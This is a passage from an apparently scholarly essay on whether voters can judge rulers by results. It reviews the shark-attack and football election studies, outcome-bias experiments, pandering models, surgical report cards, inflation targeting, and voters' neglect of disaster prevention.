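Fowler and Hall then returned to the New Jersey analysis. Achen and Bartels had left out Essex County and adjusted for counties with strong party machines, among other choices. Fowler and Hall tried 396 combinations of choices that they considered defensible. Wilson's estimated loss was smaller than in the original in 91 percent of them, and it was not statistically significant in 74 percent.

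The evidence from individual towns also weakened. Achen and Bartels had found that beach towns in Ocean County swung against Wilson by 12.8 points more than towns just inland. But they had left out one beach town, Sea Side Park, because they believed it had split in two. When Fowler and Hall put it back, the gap fell to 5.6 points and was no longer significant. Across all four beach counties, they found almost no difference between beach towns and their neighbours.

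Achen and Bartels (2018) defended their result in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*. They said the 1916 shark attacks mattered because they caused large economic losses and people explicitly blamed Wilson, neither of which is true of a typical attack. They had excluded Essex because its Democratic boss was Wilson's bitter enemy in 1912, which made that year's vote there a poor baseline. They also argued that the revised town data rested on a mistake about how shore towns used to run elections, and that the effect returned once they corrected it.

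Achen and Bartels's reply to the placebo tests is less convincing. Fowler and Hall had compared coastal and inland counties in nearly 600 state elections with no recent shark attack. They found a gap as large as New Jersey's in 32 percent of the elections and a statistically significant gap in 27 percent, when chance should produce a significant gap in about 5 percent. Achen and Bartels answered that coasts often vote differently for familiar local reasons, which doesn't show that the sharks had no effect. That is true, but some other local reason could equally have produced the gap in 1916. With one election and twenty counties, there may be no way to settle the question. *Beaches or Boarding?* (2026) returned to the case.

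Achen and Bartels's emphasis on blame also makes 1916 a less clear example of blind voting. A hotel owner who had lost a season's income and thought the federal government should have done something about the sharks was judging Wilson's response rather than blaming him for the sharks themselves, though he may have judged that response badly.

Sport offers a cleaner test because politicians don't control the results of football games. Andrew Healy, Neil Malhotra and Cecilia Mo reported in 2010 that the incumbent party did better where the local college football team had won in the ten days before an election. Fowler and Montagnes, in *Irrelevant Events like College Football Games Do Not Likely Influence Elections*, suspected that this was a fluke. A real effect should have been stronger where people cared more about college football, in the team's home county, and when the incumbent was standing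 again, but they found none of these patterns. They also found no effect of professional football.

Matthew Graham and Gregory Huber then joined Malhotra and Mo to re-run the football study, along with studies of tornadoes and of droughts and floods. They published their analysis plan in advance and added data from more recent elections. The results were mixed for each study. The football estimates got weaker, but most were still in the expected direction, and the team concluded that the evidence broadly supported the original finding.

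Fowler and Montagnes objected that most of the data were old, so the combined estimates would lean the same way even if the first result had been a fluke. In the new elections alone, most estimates pointed the other way. In their reply, *How should we think about replicating observational studies*, Graham and his colleagues accepted that the evidence was weaker than earlier research had suggested, but said that their critics overstated the weakness and had wrongly defined which years were new. On the main point Fowler and Montagnes seem right, since only new data can show whether an old result was a coincidence. A separate study, Müller and Kneafsey's *Evidence for the irrelevance of irrelevant events* (2021), supports them. It matched sports results with Irish elections going back to 1922 and found that the matches did not affect the vote.

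Economic luck is a more serious worry than sharks or football. In a 2002 study of American governors, the economist Justin Wolfers found that voters in oil-producing states tended to re-elect them when the price of oil rose and remove them when it fell, although no governor sets the world price. A 2016 study by Daniela Campello and Cesar Zucco found something similar in South America, where presidents' political fortunes in several countries followed commodity prices and American interest rates. Voters could tell when they were better off, but they apparently credited leaders who hadn't caused the improvement.

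### Why a hurricane can fairly cost votes

Voters who turn against an incumbent because of a disaster may still be reasoning well. Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg use the example of a hurricane in *Learning about Voter Rationality*. Politicians don't cause hurricanes, but the damage depends partly on how well the government maintained its infrastructure and prepared for emergencies.

Suppose that 70 percent of incumbents are good and 50 percent of challengers are. Voters learn nothing about preparedness unless a hurricane strikes, so without one they sensibly re-elect every incumbent. After a hurricane, they find out which governments had prepared and keep only the good 70 percent. Hurricanes therefore cut the re-election rate from 100 to 70 percent by helping voters identify bad incumbents, but a researcher who sees the drop might conclude that voters blame politicians for the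 weather.

The usual test of voters assumes that the result equals the ruler's quality, minus the harm done by the disaster, plus unobserved luck. A voter who knows how severe the disaster was can add the harm back, so the disaster doesn't change the incumbent's chances of re-election. But this works only if a disaster does the same harm under good and bad governments. If a flood does more harm where officials have neglected the drains, it widens the gap between the results of good and bad governments, and voters learn more from those results than they would in a dry year.

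Such a disaster can hurt or help the incumbent. Ashworth and colleagues show that the extra information it gives voters tends to hurt an incumbent who previously looked better than the challenger, because he had an advantage to lose. It can help one who looked worse, by giving him a chance to prove himself. To judge the voters, a researcher therefore has to know what they thought of both candidates beforehand and how the disaster changed what they could learn.

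This reasoning could excuse some of the voters who punished governments after droughts. It could not excuse voting on football results, which reveal nothing about a governor, and Ashworth and colleagues accept football as a fair test. However, later work has undermined the football evidence most seriously. None of this shows that voters reason as well as the model assumes, because a voter who is just angry about her flooded house would punish the same incumbent.

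### Judging in the laboratory

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by running an experiment with an invented ruler. Gregory Huber, Seth Hill and Gabriel Lenz did this in *Sources of Bias in Retrospective Decision Making* (2012), with about 4,000 participants. Each participant received a series of payments from an "allocator", and the researchers had drawn each allocator's average generosity at random. After sixteen payments, the participant chose whether to keep the allocator for another sixteen or take a new one. The payments were worth real money, and the instructions made clear that every payment counted equally.

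The participants still made mistakes. Those who learned late that they would have to choose gave too much weight to the latest payments. Participants were more likely to keep their allocator after winning a lottery that had nothing to do with him. A message that drew attention to recent performance led them to neglect earlier performance. Here the researchers knew exactly what the allocator had contributed, so they could be sure that the lottery was irrelevant.

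Hart and Matthews used a similar design and reached a more favourable conclusion. In eleven experiments, each with between 248 and 1,376 participants, participants played factory managers. They watched a worker's output for sixteen weeks, then decided whether to extend his contract or hire a replacement, and they earned bonuses in proportion to their workers' output. In some versions, co-workers obscured the worker's own contribution, much as the world economy obscures a government's.

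In Hart and Matthews's study, participants rewarded productive workers and dismissed unproductive ones without being given a summary of the figures. They often compared a worker with his colleagues. Hart and Matthews found little support for blind retrospection, in which people reward or punish someone for results he didn't control, but they found a clear recency bias, as Huber, Hill and Lenz had.

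The two sets of results are compatible. Huber, Hill and Lenz found that distractions affected people's judgments, while Hart and Matthews found that people used a helpful comparison when they were given one. In real politics, voters face plenty of distractions and have to find the helpful comparison themselves. Hart and Matthews also deliberately left out party loyalty, because they wanted to test theories of retrospection, not predict an election. The Labour supporters who accepted that the economy had got worse, but became less willing to blame their own government, were failing at the step these experiments simplify, which is deciding whether the government caused the result.

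When luck is this important, recency bias makes voters only somewhat less accurate. In the earlier example, voters who look at all four years decide correctly about 65 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for those who look only at the last year. The larger danger is that a ruler who knows about the bias can save his good results for the end of the term. Some of the bias may be easy to correct. Andrew Healy and Gabriel Lenz found in 2014 that American voters meant to judge presidents on the whole term, but relied on the election year because its figures were easier to find. When the researchers presented growth over the whole term in a convenient form, people used it.

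### Good decisions that turn out badly

Even someone who knows exactly what a decision-maker did, and why, may judge him by his luck. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described a 55-year-old man whose heart condition had forced him to stop working. An operation would relieve his pain and add about five years to his life expectancy, but 8 percent of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. In some versions of the description the operation succeeded, and in others the patient died.

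Participants rated the same decision as worse when the patient died than when the patient survived, although the doctor had known the same things in both cases. Many did this even though they agreed, when asked, that the outcome should not affect their rating. Baron and Hershey called this error outcome bias.

Judging by results is not always an error of this kind. Baron and Hershey's participants had all the relevant facts about the decision, so they could learn nothing more about its quality from the patient's death. A voter does not know what her government knew or what risks it considered, so a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision, just as a bad year was evidence of a poor ruler in the example. She makes the error if she still blames the government for the result after an inquiry has shown that it made a reasonable choice and was unlucky.

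Experts can also be swayed by results when they judge their peers, which is a problem for Aristotle's objector, who wanted doctors to answer only to doctors. Peers have less excuse for this than laymen, because they are more likely to know what the decision-maker knew. In 1991 Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to review cases in which patients had been injured, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The anaesthetists were much less likely to call the same care appropriate when the injury was permanent.

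## Does being judged by results make experts rule better?

An Athenian treasurer knew from his first day in office that a court would examine his accounts at the end of his term. Knowing this could make him more careful, even if the jurors were poor judges. It could also make him worse at his job if he began to do what jurors would like instead of what he knew the city needed.

### Deterring bad conduct and replacing bad rulers

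Fearon's *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (1999) defines one person as accountable to another if he is obliged to act on her behalf and she has the power to punish or reward him for how he does it. Citizens can use this power to deter bad conduct or to replace bad officials with better ones.

At an election, these two uses can conflict. Suppose voters have threatened to remove any mayor who neglects the roads. The mayor neglects them, but her only challenger looks even worse. Voters who care about the next four years will keep her, and if she foresees this, she has little reason to fear the threat. An Athenian jury did not have this problem, because it could fine an official whose term was over without considering who came next.

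People tend to explain what others do by their character and to overlook luck and circumstances. Glaeser and Ponzetto (2017), in *Fundamental Errors in the Voting Booth*, show that this error can make politicians behave better, because voters take good conduct as a sign of lasting qualities that deserve re-election. But the same error also leads voters to choose worse leaders.

Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025) ask in *Replacement and Reputation* whether the power to replace officials secures good rule in the long run. In their model, some politicians always work hard, while opportunists like holding office but dislike effort. Voters see only results, which depend partly on chance. If effort is not too burdensome, results reveal it fairly clearly, and politicians care about the future, even the opportunists may work hard in every term. But this also depends on what voters and politicians expect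 of each other. Voters may expect an opportunist who has earned a good reputation to coast, and so dismiss incumbents with good records, in which case some shirking continues indefinitely.

Surprisingly, voters more reliably end up with a hard-working ruler in the long run when opportunists are too hard to discipline. Opportunists then shirk often enough for voters to recognise and remove them, and voters eventually find a hard worker and keep him for good. But this could take any length of time, and the politicians in the model never retire. When luck heavily affects results, voters may need decades to be sure about a single ruler.

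In *The open society and its enemies revisited*, Popper (1988) asked much less of voters. He thought political philosophers since Plato should have asked how to set up a state so that people can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed, instead of asking who should rule. He considered dismissal by majority vote the best method so far invented, but he did not claim that the majority would usually be right.

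Popper nevertheless came close to the user argument. He quoted the Athenian leader Pericles as saying that only a few people can originate a policy but everyone can judge it. He added that people who have lived under a party's rule and felt the effects are at least somewhat qualified to judge it. He also opposed proportional representation, partly because it leads to coalitions, in which no party is clearly responsible for what the government did, making it harder for voters to know whom to judge.

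Popper's defence can hold despite considerable evidence that voters make mistakes, because a ruler whom voters can remove has less time to do harm. It doesn't follow that the threat of removal makes him rule better while he is in office.

### Doing the popular thing

Suppose a finance minister knows that an unpopular policy is right and a popular one is wrong, and wants only to keep his office. Voters learn the results before the next election with probability *q*. If they do, they keep him only if he chose the right policy. Otherwise, they go by their existing opinion and keep him only if he chose the popular one.

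The right policy then wins him the election with probability *q*, and the popular policy wins it with probability 1 − *q*. He follows his own knowledge only if *q* is greater than one half. If voters learn the results in time 40 percent of the time, the popular policy gives him a 60 percent chance of keeping office, even though he knows it is wrong. Political scientists call it pandering when someone chooses what the judges already favour against their own better information.

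The voters in this example never misjudge a result. The minister panders only because voters have no result to judge at some elections. Citizens could therefore judge finished work perfectly and still get bad government.

A minister who also cares about doing the right thing will do it at a lower *q*. If keeping office is worth δ times as much to him as choosing the right policy, then the right policy is worth δ*q* + 1 to him in total and the popular one δ(1 − *q*). He therefore chooses the right policy if δ(1 − 2*q*) is less than 1. This requires *q* to exceed 25 percent if office is worth twice as much to him as choosing the right policy, and 45 percent if it is worth ten times as much.

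The minister in this example is certain of what is right. In the model in *Leadership and Pandering* (Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts, 2001), a competent leader also knows which policy is right, but a less competent one has evidence that is informative but sometimes wrong. The popular policy is right more often than not, so choosing it looks like a sign of competence. A less competent leader may therefore choose it even when the evidence favours the unpopular policy. An article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2011) calls this an asymmetric burden of proof, because the popular choice needs less evidence in its favour.

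Whether the leader panders also depends on how he compares with his challenger. If he is far ahead, he can make an unpopular decision and still win, and if he is far behind, he may lose even if he makes the popular one. Canes-Wrone and Shotts found a similar pattern among American presidents. Those with approval ratings well above or below average were the most likely to take unpopular positions, according to Newswise's *Presidential Responsiveness in Election Year Politics*.

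Leaders can also err in the other direction. If voters are more likely to learn the results of unpopular policies, a weak leader may choose an unpopular policy he believes is wrong, hoping it succeeds by luck and makes him look brave.

Leaders who can foresee events may also choose policies according to how those events will affect their chances of re-election. In 2014 the Georgian currency began to fall sharply against the dollar, and voters turned against the government, although it could have done very little about the fall. Devdariani (2022), in *Agency Problems in Political Science*, uses this case to introduce a model in which politicians foresee such shocks and voters cannot separate their effects from those of policy. Large shocks decide the election whatever the politician does, so he has no reason to pander. If he foresees a moderately bad shock, he will probably lose even if he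 chooses the right but unpopular policy, so he may gamble on the popular one. A moderately good shock may let him win re-election even after choosing a popular policy that was wrong.

But competition between candidates doesn't always lead to pandering. Kartik, Squintani and Tinn (2024), in *Information Revelation and Pandering in Elections*, consider two candidates who each have some evidence about the best policy and announce their plans before the election. If each candidate cautiously weighs his own evidence against the conventional view, voters will tend to prefer the bolder plan, because they can infer both candidates' evidence from the two plans. Each candidate then has a reason to exaggerate. However, these voters are judging promises before there are any results.

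### Officials who should not face voters

If elections make experts pander, it may be better not to elect people to some offices. Maskin and Tirole (2004), in *The Politician and the Judge*, compare three ways of making two successive decisions. Voters can make the decisions themselves, leave them to a politician who faces re-election in between, or leave them to a "judge", an official whom nobody can remove. In their model, officials know which choice is good for the public, but some of them want the opposite.

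Suppose the popular choice is right 60 percent of the time, 80 percent of officials share the public's interests, and all officials care more about staying in office than about the policy.

| Who decides | First decision right | Second decision right | Expected number right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Politician, if voters cannot learn the result in time | 60% | 80% | 1.4 |
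| Judge | 80% | 80% | 1.6 |
| Politician, if voters are likely enough to learn it | 100% | 80% | 1.8 |

When voters can't learn the result in time, every politician makes the popular choice in her first term. The decision then only reflects what voters already thought, and because all politicians act alike, voters learn nothing about the one they elected. In her second term she faces no further election and behaves like the judge. In this situation the politician is never the best option. Here the judge is better, but direct voting would be better if only 55 percent of officials shared the public's interests.

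When voters are likely enough to learn the result, even a politician with the wrong aims makes the right choice in her first term, because she fears that they will discover her aims. Maskin and Tirole describe her as pandering to future voters, who may know more than present ones. This is the best case for the user argument, because voters need no expertise to make a hostile expert serve them if she expects them to judge her by the result.

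The same rules can also lead a politician either to pander or to do right, depending on how she expects voters to judge her. Suppose she values office four times as much as the policy, and voters learn the result 30 percent of the time. She panders if she expects voters to reward the popular choice whenever they don't know the result, but she does right if she expects them to dismiss her only when they catch her doing wrong.

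Maskin and Tirole conclude that unelected officials are most useful for technical decisions, where voters know little and results are slow to appear. Such officials also have more reason to find out what is right, since a politician who will follow public opinion anyway gains nothing from research. But Maskin and Tirole would give them less discretion than politicians, because voters can remove a politician whose choices suggest she has the wrong aims.

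They would also have independent evaluators report on how elected officials have performed, which makes voters more likely to learn the results in time. These evaluators should not face election either, or they might pander too. Voters would then rely on one expert to tell them how another had done.

### Do people really pander?

In *An Experimental Study of Electoral Incentives and Institutional Choice*, Woon (2014) tested this theory on 110 people, mostly students. Pairs of participants played politician and voter, with the same percentages as in the table, and the voters decided before learning whether the policy was right. In theory, the politicians should always have chosen the popular policy.

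The voters did reward popularity, re-electing politicians 87 percent of the time after the popular policy and 55 percent after the unpopular one. But when the unpopular policy was right, politicians who shared the voters' interests chose the popular one only 19 percent of the time.

In the sessions where re-election was worth 150 points and the preferred policy 50, participants were right not to pander. Given how voters behaved, doing the right thing earned an average of 134 points and pandering 129. In the other sessions, where re-election was worth 175 points and the policy 25, pandering would have earned about 150 points and doing the right thing 123, yet participants pandered about as rarely.

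Real politicians may be less restrained than Woon's participants, who gave up only about 27 cents when they did the right thing against their interests in a round that counted for payment. Elections also tend to remove politicians who refuse to pander, so those who survive may be more willing to do it than a group of students. In the experiment, the restraint also had a drawback, because politicians whose interests opposed the voters' ignored the election too and chose the wrong policy in 80 percent of their rounds.

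### Showing results and showing actions

Since pandering comes from voters' ignorance, showing them more may help, but that depends on what they see. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), the economist Andrea Prat distinguished information about what an expert did from information about how it turned out. An adviser with evidence against the conventional view does best to act on it if his employer will see only the result. If she will see his action and may not learn the result, he may instead do what she would expect a competent adviser to do. His decisions then get worse, and she finds it harder to judge his ability.

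Liu reaches a related conclusion about officials who must both choose a reform and carry it out. Under some conditions, they work hardest at carrying it out if the people judging them see the policy and its outcome but not the effort. Otherwise the judges reward officials for choosing a policy they like, whether or not it succeeds.

The benefits of scrutiny may outweigh this harm. In 1993 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, agreed to publish transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after five years. In a 2018 study, Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Prat compared the discussions before and after the change. Newer members, who had the most to gain from a good reputation, conformed more afterwards, as Prat's theory predicts. They also seemed to prepare more, and the study's measure of their influence suggested that this helped more than the conformity hurt.

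Showing voters the results may not help either if they have to spend time studying them. *Voter Attention and Electoral Accountability* (Devdariani and Hirsch, 2022) adds this time to the model of leaders whose competence varies. A voter looks into a policy's results only if she might find something that would change her vote, so she looks hardest when the race is close. If she is inclined to keep a fairly strong incumbent, she looks for failures, which she expects to find mainly among unpopular policies. The incumbent can then avoid her scrutiny by choosing the popular policy.

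If checking the incumbent's performance takes little effort, the voter always checks, and he has good reason to choose the right policy. If it takes a great deal of effort, she never checks, and his behaviour doesn't change. When the effort is moderate, the possibility that she will check may make him pander more. Making a government's performance figures somewhat easier to read could therefore leave voters worse off, although making them very easy to read would help. The model shows only that this could happen, not how often it does.

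### Judging part of the work

Even attentive judges usually see only some of the results. A cook who wants praise from guests who never see his kitchen has a reason to spend less time cleaning it and more time on the sauce, even if the guests judge the sauce correctly.

In a 1991 paper on workers with several tasks, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained that if an employer rewards only the task she can measure, workers shift their effort to it from the tasks she can't. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may neglect their students' curiosity and creative thinking. Suppose a job's value is the hours spent on one task multiplied by the hours spent on another. A worker on a fixed wage who divides ten hours equally produces 5 × 5, or 25. A worker whose pay depends only on the first task spends all ten hours on it and produces 10 × 0, or nothing. Holmström and Milgrom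 concluded that a fixed wage can be better than a strong incentive if people will do some work without the incentive.

An important test of this idea began in the early 1990s, when New York and Pennsylvania started publishing death rates after coronary bypass surgery for hospitals and individual surgeons, adjusted for how ill their patients were. A surgeon could improve her figure by operating better, but also by turning away patients who were more likely to die than the adjustment allowed for.

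David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues (2003) compared elderly heart patients in New York and Pennsylvania with patients elsewhere between 1987 and 1994. After the report cards were published, bypass patients in the two states were healthier than before, relative to those in other states. Their hospital spending in the year before treatment, one measure of how sick they were, fell by about 4 to 5 percent relative to patients elsewhere. The share of heart-attack patients who had a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13 percent, but the extra operations went mainly to healthier patients. Sicker patients had worse outcomes, and overall costs rose. The team concluded that the report cards had made patients worse off, at least in the short run.

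Other evidence is more favourable. New York's health department reported that the adjusted death rate after bypass surgery fell from 4.17 percent in 1989 to 2.45 percent in 1992. Eric Peterson and colleagues (1998) found that deaths within 30 days of the operation fell by 33 percent among elderly patients in New York between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19 percent nationally. They found no sign that elderly patients in New York had lost access to surgery.

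Dranove's team has the better method for detecting the harm, because it followed heart-attack patients whether or not they had surgery. The death rate among surgical patients can fall because surgeons improved or because they refused the riskiest cases. Hospitals may also have recorded more of their patients' other illnesses once those illnesses affected the score. In a 1996 survey in Pennsylvania, 63 percent of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients. But Dranove's study stopped in 1994, so it can't show whether the harm lasted.

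Later research suggests that any improvement came more from surgeons' response to the published results than from patients' choices. Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein (2006) found that New York patients who chose a top-rated surgeon or hospital had about half the risk of dying of those who chose a bottom-rated one. Good ratings did not bring hospitals or surgeons more patients, but the surgeons with the worst ratings were much more likely to stop practising. In Pennsylvania, Jonathan Kolstad (2013) found that surgeons improved when they learned how they compared with their colleagues, and that this effect was about four times as large as that of the financial incentive. Aristotle's objector, who wanted doctors to answer to doctors, could fairly say this supports him, since doctors used the results to judge themselves.

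### A central bank with a target

Central banks offer another test. Politicians often want lower interest rates before an election, because the benefits come sooner than the higher prices. In 1989 New Zealand passed a law that made its central bank independent and responsible for stable prices. The governor and the finance minister had to sign a public agreement setting an inflation target, at first 0 to 2 percent, and the government could dismiss the governor for missing it.

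The economist Carl Walsh explained in 1995 why such an arrangement might work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a central banker gains 2 units from each point of unexpected inflation, because it creates jobs, but loses π²/2 units when inflation is π percent. She lets inflation rise to 2 percent, where the loss from a little more equals the gain. But workers and businesses foresee this and raise wages and prices by 2 percent, so the inflation surprises nobody and creates no jobs. If a contract also penalizes her 2 units for each point of inflation, she aims for zero. In Walsh's model, this kind of penalty removes the temptation to inflate but still lets her respond sensibly to economic shocks. He also argued that New Zealand's threat of dismissal could have a similar effect.

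Governments applied the threat of dismissal flexibly. New Zealand's inflation soon fell, but it went slightly above the 2 percent limit in the mid-1990s. The governor, Don Brash, kept his job, and in 1996 a new government widened the target to 0 to 3 percent. The misses were much larger after the pandemic. New Zealand's inflation reached 7.3 percent in mid-2022, when the target was 1 to 3 percent, and British inflation reached 11.1 percent that October against a target of 2 percent. Neither country dismissed its governor, and New Zealand reappointed Adrian Orr while inflation was still above 7 percent. Australia did replace its governor in 2023, but many Australians were angry about his earlier statements that interest rates would probably not rise until 2024, as well as about inflation.

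The reviews examined more than the inflation figure. New Zealand's central bank concluded in 2022 that, with hindsight, it should have raised interest rates sooner, but that this would have reduced inflation only modestly. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting in 2024. He found that its forecasts had become much less accurate but were no worse than those of other forecasters facing the same shocks. He also found that some of its software was seriously out of date, which nobody could have learned from prices alone.

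Central banking meets some conditions of the user argument unusually well. Shoppers can tell that prices have jumped, though they need statisticians to distinguish 2 percent inflation from 3. The government defines success in advance, so a governor can't choose a more flattering standard afterwards. But people still disagree about how many jobs low inflation is worth. New Zealand added employment to its central bank's goals in 2018 and removed it in 2023.

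It is much harder to judge who caused a result. War, energy prices and broken supply chains pushed up prices in many countries at once, so a shopper could not tell from her bill how much of the increase was the central bank's fault.

In New Zealand the minister, not the shopper, decides whether to dismiss the central bank's governor, with advice from the bank's board, and other economists explain what went wrong. A shopper's experience of rising prices can prompt an inquiry, but specialists have to complete it. They also have to allow for the year or two that a change in interest rates usually takes to have its full effect on prices. A governor with a five-year term will still be in office when most of her decisions take full effect, but not her last ones.

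## What happens when results come late or cannot be undone?

A guest can judge Aristotle's cook as soon as he finishes eating, while the cook is still in the kitchen. If the dinner was bad, the guest has lost one evening and can eat elsewhere tomorrow. Many results of government come later or are harder to undo. A central bank governor, for example, may leave office before anyone can judge her last decisions. Such results cause trouble for the user argument in four ways.

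A result can arrive after the ruler has left and the audit is over. Citizens may judge it well, but they can no longer call him to account. A success can also be a disaster that did not happen, such as a flood that a sea wall kept out. Citizens then have no product to recognise, so the argument's first premise fails. Or a harm can build up unseen while people use the product and are satisfied with it. They then judge it less accurately than an expert would, which contradicts the second premise.

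Finally, people may see a harm only when they can no longer reverse it. The user argument can then be sound at every step and still protect nobody, because it tacitly assumes that people will have another chance to choose, as diners do at the next dinner. In 415 BCE the Athenian assembly voted to send a fleet against Sicily, and within two years Athens had lost almost the whole force. According to Thucydides, the citizens were furious with the speakers who had promoted the expedition, as if they had not voted for it themselves. They needed no expertise to see that it had failed, but by then they could not recover the ships or the men.

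### Rating the teacher before the later courses

Students usually rate a teacher as soon as a course ends, but some of what they learned shows only in later courses, under other teachers. In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) compared these ratings with later results at the US Air Force Academy, using the records of 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007.

At most universities, later results would be hard to trace to an earlier teacher, because strong students may choose certain professors and weak ones may give up the subject. The academy assigned students to professors at random, both in introductory calculus and in compulsory later courses such as physics and aeronautics. All the calculus professors followed one syllabus and set one exam. Each professor marked one question for every student on the course, so a lenient professor could not raise only his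 own students' grades.

The calculus professors made a small but measurable difference to their students' results, both in calculus and in later courses. But the professors whose students did well in calculus were generally not the ones whose students did well later. Professors with more than three years' experience tended to have worse results in calculus and better results later. The professor who ranked last for later results ranked sixth for student ratings and seventh for calculus results.

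Students gave higher ratings to professors whose classes were doing well at the time, and lower ratings to those whose classes would do well later. This was true of all six questions that Carrell and West report, including one that asked students how much they had learned. The professors had all seen the exam in advance, and Carrell and West speculate that some may have taught closely to it while others spent time on a broader understanding. They also suggest that students with poor calculus grades might have worked harder afterwards. In that case, the professors were not responsible for some of the later success, and their low ratings were fairer than they seem.

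It is less certain that popular professors harmed later learning. When Carrell and West ranked individual professors by each kind of result, the two rankings were close to opposite, with a correlation of −0.68 (−1 would mean exactly opposite and 0 unrelated). But their model's direct estimate of the relationship implies a correlation of only about −0.15, and it could easily be zero. In a 2008 version of the study, which covered more subjects, Carrell and West concluded more cautiously that ratings were poor predictors of later achievement, which is still a problem for the user argument.

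The students may have been right about the lectures. But in rating the course at the end of calculus, they were also predicting how useful the calculus would be, and Plato's Socrates had already argued that a guest predicts his own pleasure worse than the cook does. Asking the students again two years later would probably not help much. A professor better than about five in six of his colleagues raised later results by only a twentieth of a standard deviation, which no student could notice. Even a student struggling with aeronautics would have little reason to blame his old calculus teacher. The researchers could detect the effect only by combining thousands of records, and by then a university might have promoted the professor because of his ratings.

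### Votes for relief and votes for prevention

Waiting longer doesn't help when a disaster has been prevented, because the result never becomes visible. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) examines how American voters respond to spending before and after disasters. It uses figures on federal spending, disaster damage and votes in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The data cover the country's 3,141 counties, excluding Alaska, which does not report its votes by county.

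Relief spending came after a disaster and went largely to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops. Preparedness spending came beforehand and paid for measures such as flood control and firefighter training. Some counties always favour one party, so Healy and Malhotra looked at how each county's vote changed when spending there changed, allowing for national swings and disaster damage.

When the government raised relief in a county from 1 dollar to 10 dollars a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. An extra vote cost an estimated 27,000 dollars in relief. Only payments to individuals won votes, not relief for shared purposes such as clearing debris. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote.

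Yet preparedness spending was a very good investment. Counties that received more of it went on to suffer less damage, and each dollar saved about 7.37 dollars in a single four-year election cycle. Flood defences keep working after that, and Healy and Malhotra estimated the total saving at about 15 dollars, after allowing for wear and for money saved later being worth less than money saved now. This estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range of roughly 3 to 27 dollars. It is also an average, and the next dollar would save less if the government had paid for the most urgent projects first. But even 3 dollars would be a good return, and the government was spending about fifteen times as much on relief as on preparedness.

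Healy and Malhotra considered five reasons why voters might reward only relief:

- People may prefer money paid to them personally to benefits they share with everyone.
- They may not hear about prevention, because a rescue makes better news.
- They may not know whom to thank, since one president may start a project that another finishes.
- They may care too little about the future.
- They may be unable to work out what a disaster would have cost without the preparation.

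The data count against some of these explanations. Voters did not reward even projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so confusion about whom to thank is probably not the main reason. Relief in the year before an election earned about as much support as relief over three years, which suggests that voters were not very short-sighted. Large projects did no better than small ones, although Healy and Malhotra had no measure of news coverage. There is better evidence that voters prefer personal payments, but only 0.4 percent of preparedness money went to individuals, so Healy and Malhotra could not really tell whether voters would reward prevention money paid directly to them.

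They did not test the last explanation, which matters most for the user argument. A farmer who receives a cheque knows what it is worth to him, but to judge what a levee is worth, he would need to know how high the river would have risen without it. He can't learn that by looking at his dry field.

### When prevention looks suspicious

Voters could fail to reward prevention even if they cared a great deal about the future. In Gailmard and Patty's model (*Preventing Prevention*, 2019), voters do not know politicians' motives and know less than politicians about whether prevention is needed. Some politicians can also profit privately from the spending.

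Suppose, with invented numbers, that one mayor in five is corrupt and builds a flood wall whatever the risk, because he takes a share of the contract. Honest mayors build one only where it is needed, in one city in ten. Out of 100 mayors, 20 corrupt ones and 8 honest ones build walls, so about 71 percent of those who build walls are corrupt. Voters who can't judge the flood risk themselves reasonably treat a wall as a sign of corruption. An honest mayor who knows that her city needs a wall then has a reason not to build it, like the finance minister who panders to stay in office. In Gailmard and Patty's model, voters can be certain that rulers spend too little on prevention and still be right to punish one who spends more.

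Voters may also doubt that prevention will work. Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, ran an experiment in southern Malawi, where it floods almost every year. Participants chose between two imaginary candidates for parliament who differed in their efforts at prevention before a flood and relief after it. They rewarded relief efforts more than prevention efforts. But when Hartmann told them that the prevention had been effective, they valued it about as much as effective relief. Apparently they had expected it to fail, and he found no evidence that suspicions of corruption explained this.

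Over six rounds, participants who repeatedly saw prevention succeed became more willing to reward it. This gives the user argument some support, because it suggests that people will respond to a prevented disaster if they know about it. However, these participants knew only because the experimenter had told them. After a real flood, someone would have to estimate how much worse it could have been, and voters would have to trust the estimate.

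### Why voters can want prevention and not reward it

When asked, most Americans say they prefer disaster prevention to relief. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 2,932 adults in which 69 percent would put prevention first, 20 percent would put relief first, and 11 percent chose neither. Participants also rated an imaginary governor seeking re-election who had either raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on disasters, or declined to do so. Increased spending on prevention gained the governor 3.3 times as much support as increased spending on relief.

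Real votes are consistent with this. Between 1990 and 2022, American voters approved 9 of the 11 referendums (82 percent) that state legislatures put to them solely on disaster prevention. Over a similar period, they approved 75 percent of referendums from state legislatures on all subjects. Voters were clearly not refusing to pay for prevention, though 11 cases are too few for the difference to mean much.

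The survey may have made prevention sound better than it does in ordinary politics by defining it as spending in advance "to prevent a future disaster". This wording more or less implies that the policy works, which Hartmann's participants doubted.

The survey and the election results can both be right, because choosing a policy is different from rewarding a result. Survey respondents had prevention described to them and said whether they wanted it. Healy and Malhotra measured whether voters rewarded a government for prevention it had already paid for, which many of them had probably never heard about. To reward a president for a levee, a voter has to learn that his administration paid for it, that the river rose, and that the levee kept the water out. Gilens and colleagues also cite evidence that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than about prevention.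 Politicians who expect no reward for a levee have little reason to publicise it, which makes voters less likely to hear of it and reward them.

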